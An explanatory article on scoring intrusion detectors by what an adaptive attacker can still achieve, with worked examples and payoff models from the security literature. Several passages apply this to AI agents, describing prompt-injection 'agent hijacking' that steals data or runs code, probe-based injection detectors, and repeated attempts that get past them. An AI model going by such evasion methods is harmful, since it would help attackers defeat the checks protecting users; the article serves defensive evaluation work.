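# Scoring security defences by what an attacker can still do

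## What does it mean to score a defence by what an attacker can still do?

Many security defences watch a system and raise an alarm when something looks like an attack. The best known are intrusion detection systems, which monitor computers and networks. Researchers usually evaluate such defences like any other classifier, by running them on a mixture of attacks and ordinary activity and counting how often they tell the two apart. A smaller body of work measures what an attacker can still achieve while the defences are running, in units such as machines, records or physical damage.

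The two approaches can rank the same products in opposite orders. Suppose a company tests two detectors on the same 100 attacks against its customer database, and both raise false alarms equally often. Detector A flags 99 of the attacks, but the one it misses copies the whole database. Detector B flags only 80, but none of the 20 it misses can copy more than 20 records. Detector A ranks higher when scored by the number of attacks caught, but B ranks higher when scored by what an attacker can still do.

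A classifies far more cases correctly than B. Suppose the database holds a million records and every alarm stops the attack before it copies anything. An attacker who picks one of the 100 attacks at random would copy an average of 10,000 records against A and at most 4 against B. An attacker who knows the detectors would choose the attack that copies the most records, and get a million against A and 20 against B.

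### Detectors, thresholds and attackers who adapt

A detector is any mechanism that labels events as attacks or benign and raises an alarm for the attacks. Many detectors compute a number for each event and raise an alarm when that number passes a set value, the threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign events that do. Lowering the threshold generally raises both rates. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes.

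*A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) begins with a company choosing between two products. One catches a tenth more attacks than the other but raises a hundred times as many false alarms. The choice is hard, although the ROC curve does show the trade-off. Detectors A and B are equal on false alarms, and the choice between them is hard because some attacks are worth much more to the attacker than others.

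The curve is also limited when the attacker is adaptive, meaning they choose the attack knowing the defence. An evaluator draws an ROC curve by replaying the same attacks at every threshold. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) instead consider an attacker who designs a new attack for each threshold that stays just below it. Good and bad detectors then both have a detection rate of zero at every setting. They still differ in how much harm they allow, because an attacker can do less harm while staying below a tight threshold.

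The same points apply beyond networks and factories, including to AI agents. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as email, files or a browser, and it reads a lot of text written by strangers. Prompt injection is text placed in such material to make the system follow an attacker's instructions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls the attack "agent hijacking" when the target is an agent, and its examples of harm include stealing a user's sensitive data and running malicious code. Some defences are detectors in the sense above, since they read incoming text and flag what looks like an injection.

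### The general form of the measure

The quantity that separates B from A is residual attacker capability: the most an attacker can still achieve, in stated units, against a system with a given defence running at a stated false-alarm rate. As a formula:

$$R(D,\alpha)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,P(a)\mid D\ \text{running at false-alarm rate}\ \alpha\,\right]$$

Here *D* is the defence and α is its false-alarm rate. The attack space 𝒜 is the set of attacks under consideration, and *a* is one of them. The payoff *P(a)* is what the attacker gains from that attack. The expected value, 𝔼, is an average over everything left to chance, such as whether the alarm goes off. To find the score, an evaluator fixes α, works out the expected payoff of each attack, and keeps the largest. If α were not fixed, a detector that raised an alarm on every event would score perfectly while making the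 system useless.

In a made-up example of the formula, an attacker can try to copy 10, 100 or 1,000 records. Bigger thefts are easier to spot, and if an alarm goes off, the attacker gets nothing.

| Records sought | Chance of an alarm | Expected records gained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10 |

The residual attacker capability is 50 records, from the 100-record theft. If an engineer improves the detector until it catches the 1,000-record theft every time, the average detection rate rises a little but the score stays at 50. If the engineer instead raises the chance of detecting the 100-record theft to 80%, the score falls to 20. Improving the score therefore requires work on the attack that a sensible attacker would choose. The score also treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 records as no worse than the certain loss of 10. A defender who could not survive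 the larger loss may want to replace the expected value with a limit on the chance of a disaster.

Urbina and colleagues come closest to this general form. They measure the most that an undetected attacker can change a safety-related quantity, such as the acidity of water in a treatment plant, per unit of time, and plot this against the expected time between false alarms. Their attacker must never trip the alarm, whereas the attacker in the table may risk doing so.

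The word "capability" has several meanings in related literature. In "residual attacker capability" it means the power the attacker has left. *Evaluation of Classifiers* (Cárdenas and Baras, 2006) uses "capabilities of the adversary" for the powers that the evaluator grants the attacker at the outset. The "intrusion detection capability" that Cárdenas and colleagues review is an information-theoretic score of how well a detector's alarms separate attacks from benign events, so a high value is good for the defender. In computer security more widely, a capability is also an unforgeable token that lets the program holding it do a particular thing, such as read one file.

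### Five choices behind every score

To compute the attacker's maximum payoff, an evaluator must first specify five things: the possible attacks, how the payoff is defined, what the attacker knows, how many attempts they get, and what the defender does after an alarm. Cárdenas and Baras proposed a similar approach for security classifiers in general. They ask the evaluator to state what information the attacker has, the class of feasible attackers, the attacker's goal, and the metric. They call a system secure only if it meets the metric for every attacker in that class.

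Of the choices an evaluator makes, the attack space can most easily make a defence look stronger than it is. The evaluator describes this space by parameters that the attacker can set, such as the number of machines to contact per minute or of records to request per query. In one of Cárdenas and Baras's examples, the attacker controls only how often to attack. In another, the attacker can also alter the features that the classifier observes, and is much more dangerous as a result. Enlarging the space can raise the most an attacker can achieve but never lower it, so a low score may reflect a strong defence or just a short list of attacks. If evaluators search only part of the space, the worst attack they find gives a lower bound on that maximum. Detector B's ceiling of 20 records is such a bound, because it covers only the 100 attacks in the test and an untested attack might do better. For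 prompt injection, where the attacker can write almost any text, the gap between the bound and the true maximum could be large. CAISI advises that tests of agent hijacking should be adaptive, because red teaming (deliberate attack by testers) can expose new weaknesses in systems that already resist the known attacks.

A score can also account for the attacker's payoff, and the evaluation in *BASIS* (2026) does part of this. *BASIS* is a prompt-injection defence that trains small classifiers, or probes, on a model's attention activity. Its evaluation distinguishes inputs that merely contain an injection from inputs whose injection compromises the model. It measures residual attack success as the share of all attack inputs that both compromise the model and get past the detector. This excludes injections that the detector misses but that don't compromise the model. Every remaining breach still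 counts the same, whether it reveals one calendar entry or empties a mailbox. Measuring payoff in records or money would distinguish these breaches, but somebody must choose the unit, and a count of records copied can't measure the success of an attacker who wants to delete files. Separate scores for separate goals are often less misleading than a single total that relies on invented conversion rates.

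How much the attacker knows can matter as much as what they can do. Urbina and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defender's model of the physical process, the statistical test and the threshold. In its stronger setting, the *BASIS* evaluation lets the attacker see the probes' scores. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016), in *A Survey on Security Metrics*, describe a measure of password strength that counts the guesses an attacker with a particular cracking algorithm would need. They advise caution with results from a single algorithm, since different algorithms can give very different results. The same caution applies to residual attacker capability, which is always specific to one defence and one attacker. Assuming full knowledge gives an upper bound on what less informed attackers with the same means could do, though that bound may be far above anything the defender will meet.

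Attackers can also try again. If the thief in the table can return from a new address after each alarm, the 100-record attack yields an average of 50 records per attempt, however many attempts the thief makes. Repeated attempts also matter with AI models because the same injected text may fail once and work the next time. *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* (Weights & Biases, 2025) reports that when the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) repeated its attacks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, the rate would pass 80% on the second attempt. The smaller rise suggests that some attacks fail almost every time while others succeed after a few attempts, a difference that a single average doesn't show.

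The defender's response to an alarm determines how much of the gain the attacker keeps. Collins (2009), in *Payoff Based IDS Evaluation*, allows the defender to block an attacking machine or to restore a compromised one. Restoring a hijacked computer takes it back from the attacker, so detection eliminates the payoff. An attacker who was only mapping the network keeps the map. Similarly, an attacker who has stolen data keeps the copy.

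Suppose the alarms in the table go off when a theft is half complete, and the attacker keeps the records already taken. The 1,000-record theft then yields 500 records when the detector catches it and 1,000 when it does not, for an average of 505. The score rises from 50 to 505, even though the detection rates have not changed.

### Worst case and average

The formula takes a maximum, so it is a worst-case score. An average score instead takes a mean over the attack space, weighting each attack by how often the evaluator expects to see it. A measure built on payoff can also be an average. For example, *On the Limits of Payload-Oblivious Network Attack Detection* (Collins and Reiter, 2008) adds up the attacker's gains over the whole space.

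Scoring by the average or by the worst case can change which detector we choose. If the database held only 300 records and each attack that B missed took the full 20, an attacker who picked at random would take 3 records on average from A and 4 from B, so A would be better. An attacker who knew the detectors would take all 300 from A but still only 20 from B. The average is a reasonable guide for automated attacks that hit every target the same way regardless of its defence, but the worst case is a better guide once the attacker can study or probe the defence.

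Cárdenas and colleagues used recorded data to test whether pessimistic assumptions about the attacker help. They built a simple detector for buffer overflows, attacks in which over-long input overwrites a program's memory. It raised an alarm whenever a program ran with a buffer longer than a threshold. The evaluation data held 81,108 program runs and 13 attacks. A threshold of 399 caught all 13 attacks with about three false alarms per 10,000 benign runs, while a threshold of 773 caught 10 and raised no false alarms. With a penalty of 850 for a missed attack and 100 for a false alarm, the lower threshold had a slightly lower expected penalty, at 0.028 per run. The researchers then assumed that an adversary could slip a tenth of attacks past the detector and cause some extra false alarms, which led them to prefer the higher threshold. On three other weeks of data, the penalty per run was 0.069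 with the lower threshold, more than twice the forecast, and 0.027 with the higher one.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. It covers only thirteen attacks, its costs are the defender's losses rather than the attacker's gains, and part of the change between the two periods came from ordinary programs that happened to run with long inputs.

Averages can mislead about AI agents too. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), a study of an AI agent system, reports a worst-case risk across its experimental runs of more than twice the average. Its defences lowered the measured risk by 0.15 for injections that confuse the model about who is speaking, but it rose by 0.01 for hidden instructions. An attacker free to choose would seriously consider hidden instructions. These figures are changes in a risk proxy with no natural unit, so they cannot show how much more such an attacker would gain.

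Worst-case scores also have drawbacks. Cárdenas and colleagues concede that if the pessimistic scenario never happens, the operator may have given up performance for nothing. The scores can also change sharply, because each depends on a single attack. If someone finds one new attack that gets past detector B and copies the whole database, B's detection rate falls by less than a percentage point, but its residual attacker capability goes from 20 records to a million.

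## What do accuracy-based measures of intrusion detectors leave out?

An evaluator can measure an intrusion detector's accuracy as the share of all events it classifies correctly, or report separate rates for attacks and benign events. Both methods can be misleading when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's computers log 1,000,000 events a day, including 20 intrusions. A detector that never raises an alarm classifies 99.998% of events correctly. A detector that catches all 20 intrusions but also raises an alarm on 0.1% of benign events scores only 99.9%, because its roughly 1,000 false alarms a day outnumber the first detector's 20 missed intrusions.

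### When most alarms are false

The second detector is clearly more useful than the silent one, but its operators receive about 1,020 alarms a day and only 20 are real. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that for this reason the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detection system. The base rate, *p*, is the share of events that are intrusions. People commit the fallacy when they judge an alarm by the detector's error rates and forget how small *p* is. If *d* is the detection rate and α the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

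$$\Pr(\text{intrusion}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{d\,p}{d\,p+\alpha(1-p)}\approx\frac{20}{20+1{,}000}\approx 2\%$$

Missing some intrusions hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. If the detector caught only 14 of the 20, that share would be about 1.4%. If it caught all 20, cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would raise the share to 17%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only one false alarm for every 50,000 benign events.

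False alarms also cost money. In *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, Iannacone and Bridges (2019) revisited a network detector from their earlier work, which had caught the simulated attack in its test with a false-alarm rate of 2.84%. The detector scores the network every 30 seconds, so that rate means about 2,450 false alarms a month. At their estimate of $80 of staff time per alarm, these cost $196,320 a month. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers should analyse false alarms as closely as correct detections.

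The base-rate calculation shows how far operators can trust an alarm, which the ROC curve doesn't. It can't serve as a score by itself, because a detector's alarms can be very trustworthy when it raises almost none. Cárdenas and colleagues therefore plot the detection rate against the share of alarms that are real, with a separate line for each plausible base rate. They call the result an intrusion detector operating characteristic (IDOC) curve. It shows operators how many intrusions the detector will catch and how much staff time will go on false alarms.

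Every intrusion still counts the same on this curve, whether it is a harmless network scan or the theft of the customer database. The detection rate also depends on how many attacks of each kind the test's builders included. The US defence research agency DARPA sponsored an influential test of this kind in 1998, with simulated traffic and hundreds of attacks. As Iannacone and Bridges recount, critics objected that conspicuous but low-impact probing and denial-of-service attacks made up a large part of it. A detector could therefore score well on that test by catching mainly low-impact attacks.

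### Putting a price on mistakes

Expected-cost models give each kind of mistake a price. Cárdenas and colleagues set out a general version that combines ideas from Gaffney and Ulvila (2001) and from Stolfo and colleagues (2000), whose work covered fraud as well as intrusions. If correct decisions cost nothing, a false alarm costs *c<sub>F</sub>* and a missed attack costs *c<sub>M</sub>*, the expected cost per event is:

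$$K=c_F\,\alpha(1-p)+c_M(1-d)\,p$$

An operator can use this to choose a threshold. Suppose a missed attack costs as much as 1,000 false alarms. Raising the false-alarm rate by a tenth of a percentage point adds about 1,000 false alarms a day, so the change is worth making only if it catches more than one extra attack a day. With 20 attacks a day, that means raising the detection rate by more than five percentage points.

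Gaffney and Ulvila's own formula also lets the operator overrule the detector when that is cheaper. With *C* for the ratio *c<sub>M</sub>*/*c<sub>F</sub>*, and the cost of one false alarm as the unit, it reads:

$$K=\min\{C(1-d)p,\ (1-\alpha)(1-p)\}+\min\{C\,d\,p,\ \alpha(1-p)\}$$

The first term covers events without an alarm, where the operator either accepts the missed attacks or investigates everything. The second covers the alarms, which the operator either ignores or answers. Take a detector that catches 18 of the 20 intrusions and raises 1,000 false alarms. If a missed attack costs less than about 56 times as much as a false alarm, the operator should ignore every alarm, because answering the 1,000 false alarms would cost more than suffering the 18 intrusions. If a missed attack costs more than about 500,000 times as much, the operator should investigate every event. The detector does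 not affect the operator's decisions in either case.

Gu, Fogla and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability*, object that at extreme cost ratios the expected cost no longer depends on the detector's error rates, and that nobody has an objective way to choose the ratio. More usefully, Cárdenas and colleagues conclude from the same behaviour that when the cheapest policy is to ignore the alarms, the detector isn't good enough for where the company wants to use it. A company that can't say roughly what a missed attack would cost will struggle to judge this with any measure.

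A more serious limitation is that *c<sub>M</sub>* assigns the same cost to every missed attack. Whatever that cost is, the calculated cost of detector A from the introduction is a twentieth of B's, even though the one attack A missed exposed the whole database. Economists who study security budgets avoid this by estimating a separate cost for each kind of attack. To calculate the annual loss expectancy, they multiply each cost by how often that kind of attack happens in a year and add up the results. But attackers can change those frequencies. If a new defence stops the most common attack, the formula counts all of that loss as saved, although some of the attackers will switch to another method.

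### Measuring information instead of money

Gu and colleagues wanted a score that needs no prices. They treat the detector as a source of information about which events are intrusions. Let *X* record whether an event is an intrusion and *Y* whether the detector raises an alarm. The entropy *H(X)* is the uncertainty about *X*, in bits, before anyone looks at the alarms, and *H(X|Y)* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference between them is the mutual information *I(X;Y)*. The intrusion detection capability is the share of the original uncertainty that the alarms remove:

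$$C_{ID}=\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(X)}=\frac{H(X)-H(X\mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

In the running example, with all 20 intrusions caught and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the calculation goes as follows.

1. With a base rate of 20 in a million, *H(X)* is about 0.000341 bits per event, or 341 bits for the day.
2. Events without an alarm leave no uncertainty, because this detector misses nothing.
3. Each alarm has a 2% chance of being real, which leaves about 0.139 bits of uncertainty. The 1,020 alarms together leave 142 bits.
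4. The score is (341 − 142) / 341, or about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The capability score combines the base rate, missed attacks and false alarms. Gu and colleagues compare two detectors facing a base rate of one in 100,000. The first has a false-alarm rate of 0.2% and misses 1% of intrusions, while the second has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and misses 30%. The second is better if judged only by the share of alarms that are real, at 0.7% against 0.5%. But the first has the higher capability score, at 0.49 against 0.34, and most defenders would surely prefer it.

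Cárdenas and colleagues showed, however, that choosing the threshold with the highest *C<sub>ID</sub>* is the same as minimising an expected cost in which each outcome has a cost of −log Pr(*X*|*Y*). For one detector from the 1998 DARPA test, the implied cost was 15.5 for a missed attack and 0.216 for a false alarm, a ratio of 72. This ratio depends only on the detector's error rates and the base rate, so two organisations with the same rates would get the same ratio even if a missed attack would do far more damage to one of them. Gu and colleagues present their score as a complement to cost analysis for cases without a good model of risk, and they leave attacks on the detector itself out of scope. The score depends only on *p*, *d* and α, so detector A still scores higher than detector B.

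### An attacker who changes the rates

All of these measures assume that attackers behave the same after the company installs the detector as they did before. Cárdenas and colleagues identified this assumption and built an evaluation without it, which was a real step towards the adaptive attacker. Their intruder knows the evaluator's estimates, the ROC curve, the chosen threshold and the costs. The intruder can then change three things within limits that the evaluator sets: how often attacks happen, what share *h* of them slips past the detector, and what share *g* of benign events raises extra alarms. The rates become:

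$$d'=d(1-h),\qquad \alpha'=\alpha+g(1-\alpha)$$

The evaluator calculates the expected cost at each threshold under the worst behaviour within the limits, and picks the threshold where that cost is lowest. In the running example, a missed attack again costs as much as 1,000 false alarms. The ordinary evaluation gives a daily cost of 1,000, all from false alarms. If the intruder doubles the number of attacks to 40, hides a tenth of them and triggers an alarm on one benign event in 10,000, the daily cost rises to about 5,100, from 1,100 false alarms and four missed attacks.

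The researchers also apply the idea to wireless networks in which devices pass on each other's messages. A "watchdog" device listens to check that its neighbour forwards messages. In the example, it catches 75% of dropped messages but also raises a false alarm for half of the forwarded ones. Selfish devices want the watchdog to make mistakes so that the operator gives up on it. If the watchdog always trusts what it hears, its neighbour can push its error rate to 50% by behaving honestly. If it instead raises no alarm a fifth of the time, whatever it hears, its error rate is 40% no matter what the neighbour does. Some randomness in the response can therefore be the best defence against an attacker who adapts, which an evaluation with fixed attacks would never show.

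The framework has two important gaps. The evaluator has to guess the limits on the intruder, which the researchers admit is not easy. They also aim to find the detector that does best against the worst type of attack, but their intruder changes only rates and can't choose between a scan and a theft. The consequences appear when they apply the same method to the IDOC curve. The worst intruder by expected cost attacks as often as possible in most practical cases, but the worst by the IDOC curve attacks as rarely as possible, because rarer attacks make each alarm less likely to be real. If the intruder in the running example cut the attacks from 20 to 10 and used the same tricks, the share of real alarms would fall from 2% to 0.8%. The score would be worse, but the company would suffer one missed intrusion a day instead of two. Deciding which case is worse would require a measure of the attacker's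 payoff.

### Costs that grow with time

None of the scores so far depends on when the alarm goes off. Iannacone and Bridges include time in a model that adds up everything a defence costs in dollars: losses from breaches, staff time, and resources such as software licences and data storage. The loss from a breach grows while the attack continues. For a planned competition between detectors, they set the loss after *t* minutes at:

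$$f(t)=\$14{,}800\times 2^{-25/t^2}$$

The maximum loss is based on 100 files at $148 each, an industry estimate of the average cost of a breached customer record, and half of the loss occurs within five minutes. By this formula, an attack detected after 90 seconds costs about $7, one detected after three minutes about $2,160, and one detected after ten minutes about $12,400. A detection rate would count all three the same.

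Iannacone and Bridges tried the model on simulated detectors over one hour. Each alarm cost $80 to check, each real attack another $400 to clean up, and each megabyte of data that the detector used $150. These are four of their cases, with 12 attacks in the hour:

| Detector | Time to detect | Attacks detected | Alarms that are real | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low data use, medium speed | 90 seconds | 100% | 18.5% | $11,010 |
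| High data use, high speed | 15 seconds | 100% | 23.1% | $12,260 |
| High data use, medium speed | 90 seconds | 100% | 23.1% | $12,340 |
| No detector | Never | 0% | None raised | $159,093 |

The standard rates rank the two detectors with high data use equally, above the one with low data use. The cost model ranks the detector with low data use first and gives the other two different ranks. It includes a unit of harm, the value of a fast response and the running costs of the defence, which the earlier measures lack.

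But the winner depends heavily on the price of data. The researchers multiplied an estimate of $3.40 per gigabyte by 43,800 to make one hour's data costs comparable to that hour's unusually large number of attacks. At any price below about $71 per megabyte, the fastest detector would have won. They argue that wrong inputs needn't change the ranking of similar tools as long as every tool gets the same inputs, but here changing one shared input reverses the order of the top two.

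The attackers in the simulation don't adapt. They start at random times, and the losses they cause follow the same curve whichever detector they face. An attacker who knew that a detector needed 90 seconds to detect an attack would take the most valuable files first. The dollar figures measure the defender's losses, which can differ greatly from the attacker's gains. For example, an attack that wrecks a server may be very expensive for its owner without earning the attacker any money.

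### What evaluators report in practice

These proposals have had limited influence. In 2006, Cárdenas and colleagues wrote that researchers proposing new detectors rarely used any of the alternative metrics. In 2019, Iannacone and Bridges found that since the early public datasets, researchers had mostly produced newer data and paid little attention to how to score detectors.

The most recent broad evidence comes from industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and utilities. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 studies from 2019 to 2026, nearly all surveys, which together covered 83 datasets. It found that researchers still report plain accuracy, despite the problem with rare attacks, but more often report precision (the share of alarms that are real), recall (another name for the detection rate) and the F1 score (the harmonic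 mean of precision and recall). That is an improvement, since the detector with 99.9% accuracy in the running example has an F1 score of only 0.04.

However, these numbers all come from counting right and wrong classifications. Kampourakis and colleagues say that detection delay, false alarms per unit of time and alarms per attack are rarely and inconsistently reported, although they give no count for detection delay. None of the 18 studies reports tests on streaming data, where a detector has to keep up with events as they arrive. Because the review mostly covers other surveys, its findings show what reviewers discussed and can't be used to work out exactly what share of detector papers measured delay.

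Detection delay is easy to miss because most evaluations score each record separately. Suppose an attack on a pump lasts an hour and the data contain one record per minute. A detector that raises alarms only during the first 30 minutes has the same recall, 50%, as one that raises them only during the last 30, when the pump may already be broken. Garcia and colleagues, whose work Iannacone and Bridges review, proposed giving early detections up to twice the weight of late ones. This rewards speed but doesn't relate it to damage. Iannacone and Bridges adapted the scheme to their simulation and found that the scores depended on how many time intervals they used.

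Better scoring would also require better data. Many of the industrial datasets mark a broad stretch of time as an attack without recording when the physical process first went wrong, so nobody can calculate the delay from them. Only 20 of the 83 cover the impact of an attack, such as lost production or damaged equipment. None has explicit records from the lowest level of the plant, where sensors and actuators meet the physical process. To score these detectors by the damage they allow, an evaluator would usually have to run new experiments.

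### Why researchers still measure accuracy

There are good reasons to keep measuring accuracy. Once someone has recorded and labelled a set of events, any research group can easily replay it and check another group's results. Cárdenas and colleagues used the DARPA data for their experiment while acknowledging its critics, partly because other researchers could reproduce the results. Measuring accuracy also doesn't require a theory of what attackers want. A detector whose ROC curve lies above another's at every false-alarm rate is the better choice at every base rate, however missed attacks and false alarms are weighted, provided that the attacks stay the same and all missed attacks do equal harm.

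Scores that measure more than accuracy also have problems. DARPA once ran a contest for programs that find and repair software flaws, and scored each entry by multiplying together points for availability, security and successful attacks on rivals. According to Iannacone and Bridges, one competitor claimed to have simulated an entry that did nothing, and concluded that it would have come third. Scores based on costs or payoffs also depend on someone judging what an attack is worth, whereas a detection rate requires only labelled data.

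Measuring what an attacker can still achieve also requires detection rates. The introduction's table of three possible thefts used a separate rate for each. If the evaluator had published only their average, 53%, nobody could have worked out which theft was the attacker's best choice. Researchers who already test detectors on labelled attacks could report the rate for each kind of attack with almost no extra work.

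## How can detection rates be turned into an attacker's expected gain?

An evaluator with a separate detection rate for each kind of attack can calculate the attacker's expected gain by multiplying what each attack would gain by the chance that the attacker keeps it. Collins and Reiter did this in 2008 for intruders on a large computer network. They found that several detectors that were good at raising alarms mostly caught attacks that would have gained little, so an intruder could do well by attacking less aggressively.

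The payoff formulas cover two attacker goals. In a takeover attack, called acquisition, the intruder wants to control as many machines as possible. In a scanning attack, the intruder only wants to know which addresses have a machine that answers. The two look alike in traffic records because in both cases one machine contacts unusually many addresses in a short time. But the two intruders lose very different amounts when an alarm is raised, so each attack has its own formula.

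### The attacks an intruder could choose

The researchers used records of SSH traffic (SSH is a protocol for logging in to another machine remotely) from a network of more than 16 million addresses. Routers had stored the traffic as NetFlow records, which list who communicated with whom, when and how much, but not what they sent. A detector that uses these records can therefore detect only unusual patterns of contact, not malicious content.

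Collins and Reiter therefore described attacks only by properties that appear in the log. They call the result an observable attack space. Guessing passwords and exploiting a software flaw are the same attack in this space if they leave the same records. The space has two parameters:

- Aggressiveness, *a*, is the number of different addresses the intruder contacts in 30 seconds.
- The success rate, *s*, is the share of those addresses where a server answers. An intruder with a good list of servers has a high *s*, while one who guesses addresses has a low one.

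An intruder with *a* = 40 and *s* = 0.5 reaches 20 servers every 30 seconds. The study tested five detectors against such intruders, each of which calculates one number for every 30 seconds of traffic:

| Detector | What it measures | Alarm threshold | Basis of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph size | Machines using SSH | 447 | About 3.5 standard deviations above the mean of 299 |
| Largest group | Machines in the largest connected group | 110 | About 3.5 standard deviations above the mean of 35 |
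| Address entropy | How evenly connections spread over servers | 8.105 | About 3.5 standard deviations above the mean of 6.88 |
| Busiest client | Servers that the busiest machine contacts | 150 | Highest value in the benign training data |
| Failed connections | Longest run of failures by one machine | 6 | A formula from the detector's designers |

The largest-group detector represents each machine as a dot and draws a line between any two that communicate. SSH users need a password or key for each server, so the dots form many small, separate groups. An intruder may have a list of servers but rarely knows who normally uses them, so they may contact servers in several groups, which joins those groups into one large one.

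An intruder could defeat the original failed-connections detector by contacting a known server after every few failures, breaking up the run. When Collins and Reiter adapted the detector, they prevented this by shuffling each interval's records before counting.

The researchers set the thresholds so that the five detectors together would raise about one false alarm per eight-hour shift. A shift contains 960 intervals of 30 seconds, so the combined false-alarm rate is about 0.1%, or about 0.02% for each detector if their errors are independent. They admit that the errors aren't really independent.

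The training data also needed cleaning, because careless intruders scan SSH servers all the time. *A Protocol Graph Based Anomaly Detection System* (Collins, 2008), the doctoral thesis that contains a longer version of the study, mentions scanners that contacted more than 50,000 machines in 30 seconds. Such traffic would have pushed the thresholds far too high, so the researchers filtered it out and kept 5,619 of the 7,200 intervals recorded over five business days. The forecast of one false alarm per shift therefore applies to cleaned traffic, and operators would also receive alarms about the careless scans.

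### Measuring the chance of detection

To estimate how often the detectors would catch each attack, the researchers added simulated attacks to real traffic from the following week. They tried 14 levels of aggressiveness, from 10 to 140 addresses, and 10 success rates, from 10% to 100%. For each of the 140 combinations, they ran 100 simulations, each on one of 50 randomly selected intervals. They estimated *P*, the probability of detection in one 30-second attempt, as the share of simulations that raised an alarm.

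They call the full set of these probabilities a detection surface, because plotting them against aggressiveness and success rate produces a surface. For the five detectors combined, the probability of detection rises with aggressiveness and falls, more gently, as the success rate increases. An alarm is practically certain at 100 addresses or more, but unlikely at 40 addresses with a 50% success rate.

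The largest-group detector's detection rate rises from about 20% to 70%, mainly as the attacker becomes more aggressive. The failed-connections detector's rate depends mostly on how many connections succeed, falling from about 60% when few do to about 10% when nearly all do. The graph-size detector mostly catches between 5% and 15% of attacks, and the address-entropy detector always catches less than 6%. The largest-group and failed-connections detectors are each strong where the other is weak, so an operator would do well to run them together.

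The next step is to work out what the intruder gains at each point in the attack space.

### The gain from taking over machines

In the takeover model, the intruder attacks from one machine, the bot, and makes *k* attempts of 30 seconds each. The model assumes that the intruder takes over every server that answers, which gives *a·s* machines per attempt and *a·s·k* in total. If any attempt raises an alarm, the defender blocks the bot and restores every machine it has taken, leaving the intruder with nothing. The chance of getting through one attempt without an alarm is 1 − *P*. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *P*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the expected number of machines is:

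$$H_{\text{takeover}}=a\,s\,k\,(1-P)^k$$

More attempts bring in more machines but put all the earlier ones at risk. For the intruder who reaches 20 servers per attempt, the formula gives these results at two made-up detection rates:

| Attempts | Machines taken if no alarm | Expected machines kept, *P* = 0.05 | Expected machines kept, *P* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 19 | 10 |
| 5 | 100 | 77 | 3 |
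| 10 | 200 | 120 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 400 | 143 | Almost 0 |
| 40 | 800 | 103 | Almost 0 |

The intruder does best against the weaker detector by stopping after about 20 attempts, or ten minutes, for an expected gain of 143 machines. Against the stronger detector, which has ten times the detection rate, the intruder does best by stopping after one attempt, and the expected gain falls to 10 machines, about a fourteenth as many.

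Going from *k* − 1 attempts to *k* multiplies the attacker's expected gain by *k*(1 − *P*)/(*k* − 1), which is greater than one whenever *k* is less than 1/*P*. The attacker should therefore stop after about 1/*P* attempts. When *P* is small, the expected gain at that point is roughly 0.37 × *a·s*/*P*, so halving the detection rate roughly doubles it.

Collins and Reiter give a slightly different limit, *k* < (1 − *P*)/*P*, which appears to be one too low. The likely explanation is in the thesis, where Collins derives the same expression as the condition for adding one more attempt to the *k* already made. The best number of attempts is therefore one higher than the largest *k* that meets the condition. The difference hardly matters for a weak detector. At *P* = 0.05, it lowers the intruder's maximum expected gain from 143.4 machines to 143.0. At *P* = 0.5, however, the intruder should make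 no attempts under the printed limit, although a single attempt would gain 10 machines on average.

### The gain from scanning

An attacker who is only scanning keeps the results after an alarm, because the defender can only block the bot. To avoid a long run of failures, the attacker mixes in servers already known to exist. These known servers make up a share *s* of each attempt, so only *a*(1 − *s*) of the addresses yield new information.

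If the chance of detection is *P* each time, the bot lasts for 1/*P* attempts on average, including the one that raises the alarm. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of addresses scanned:

$$H_{\text{scan}}=\frac{a(1-s)}{P}$$

Here is how the two goals compare when each attempt gains 20 machines or 20 newly scanned addresses:

| Chance of detection per attempt | Best expected takeover | Expected addresses scanned |
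|---|---|---|
| 5% | 143 | 400 |
| 20% | 33 | 100 |
| 50% | 10 | 40 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 |

A perfect detector reduces the takeover gain to zero, but a scanner still keeps the results of the first attempt, which makes loud scanning attractive. In Collins and Reiter's results, the best quiet scan contacts 20 addresses per attempt and lasts about 50 attempts, or 25 minutes, which implies a detection rate of about 2%. If four-fifths of the contacts were decoys, the scanner would learn about 4 new addresses per attempt, or 200 in total. A scanner who contacted 50,000 addresses in the first 30 seconds, with no decoys, would learn about all of them before the defender could respond.

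The researchers' plot of scanning gains stops at 140 addresses per attempt, but they note that the gains keep rising beyond that. The detectors therefore barely limit scanning. A faster response would limit it more. If the defender could block the bot after three seconds instead of 30, the loud scanner would learn about 5,000 addresses.

### Comparing the five detectors

To give each detector a single score for takeover attacks, Collins and Reiter calculated its efficiency. They added up the machines that intruders would expect to keep at every point in the attack space, using the best number of attempts at each. They then divided by the number that intruders would take in the same attempts with no detector, and subtracted the result from one:

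$$E=1-\frac{\sum_{a,s} a\,s\,k\,(1-P)^k}{\sum_{a,s} a\,s\,k}$$

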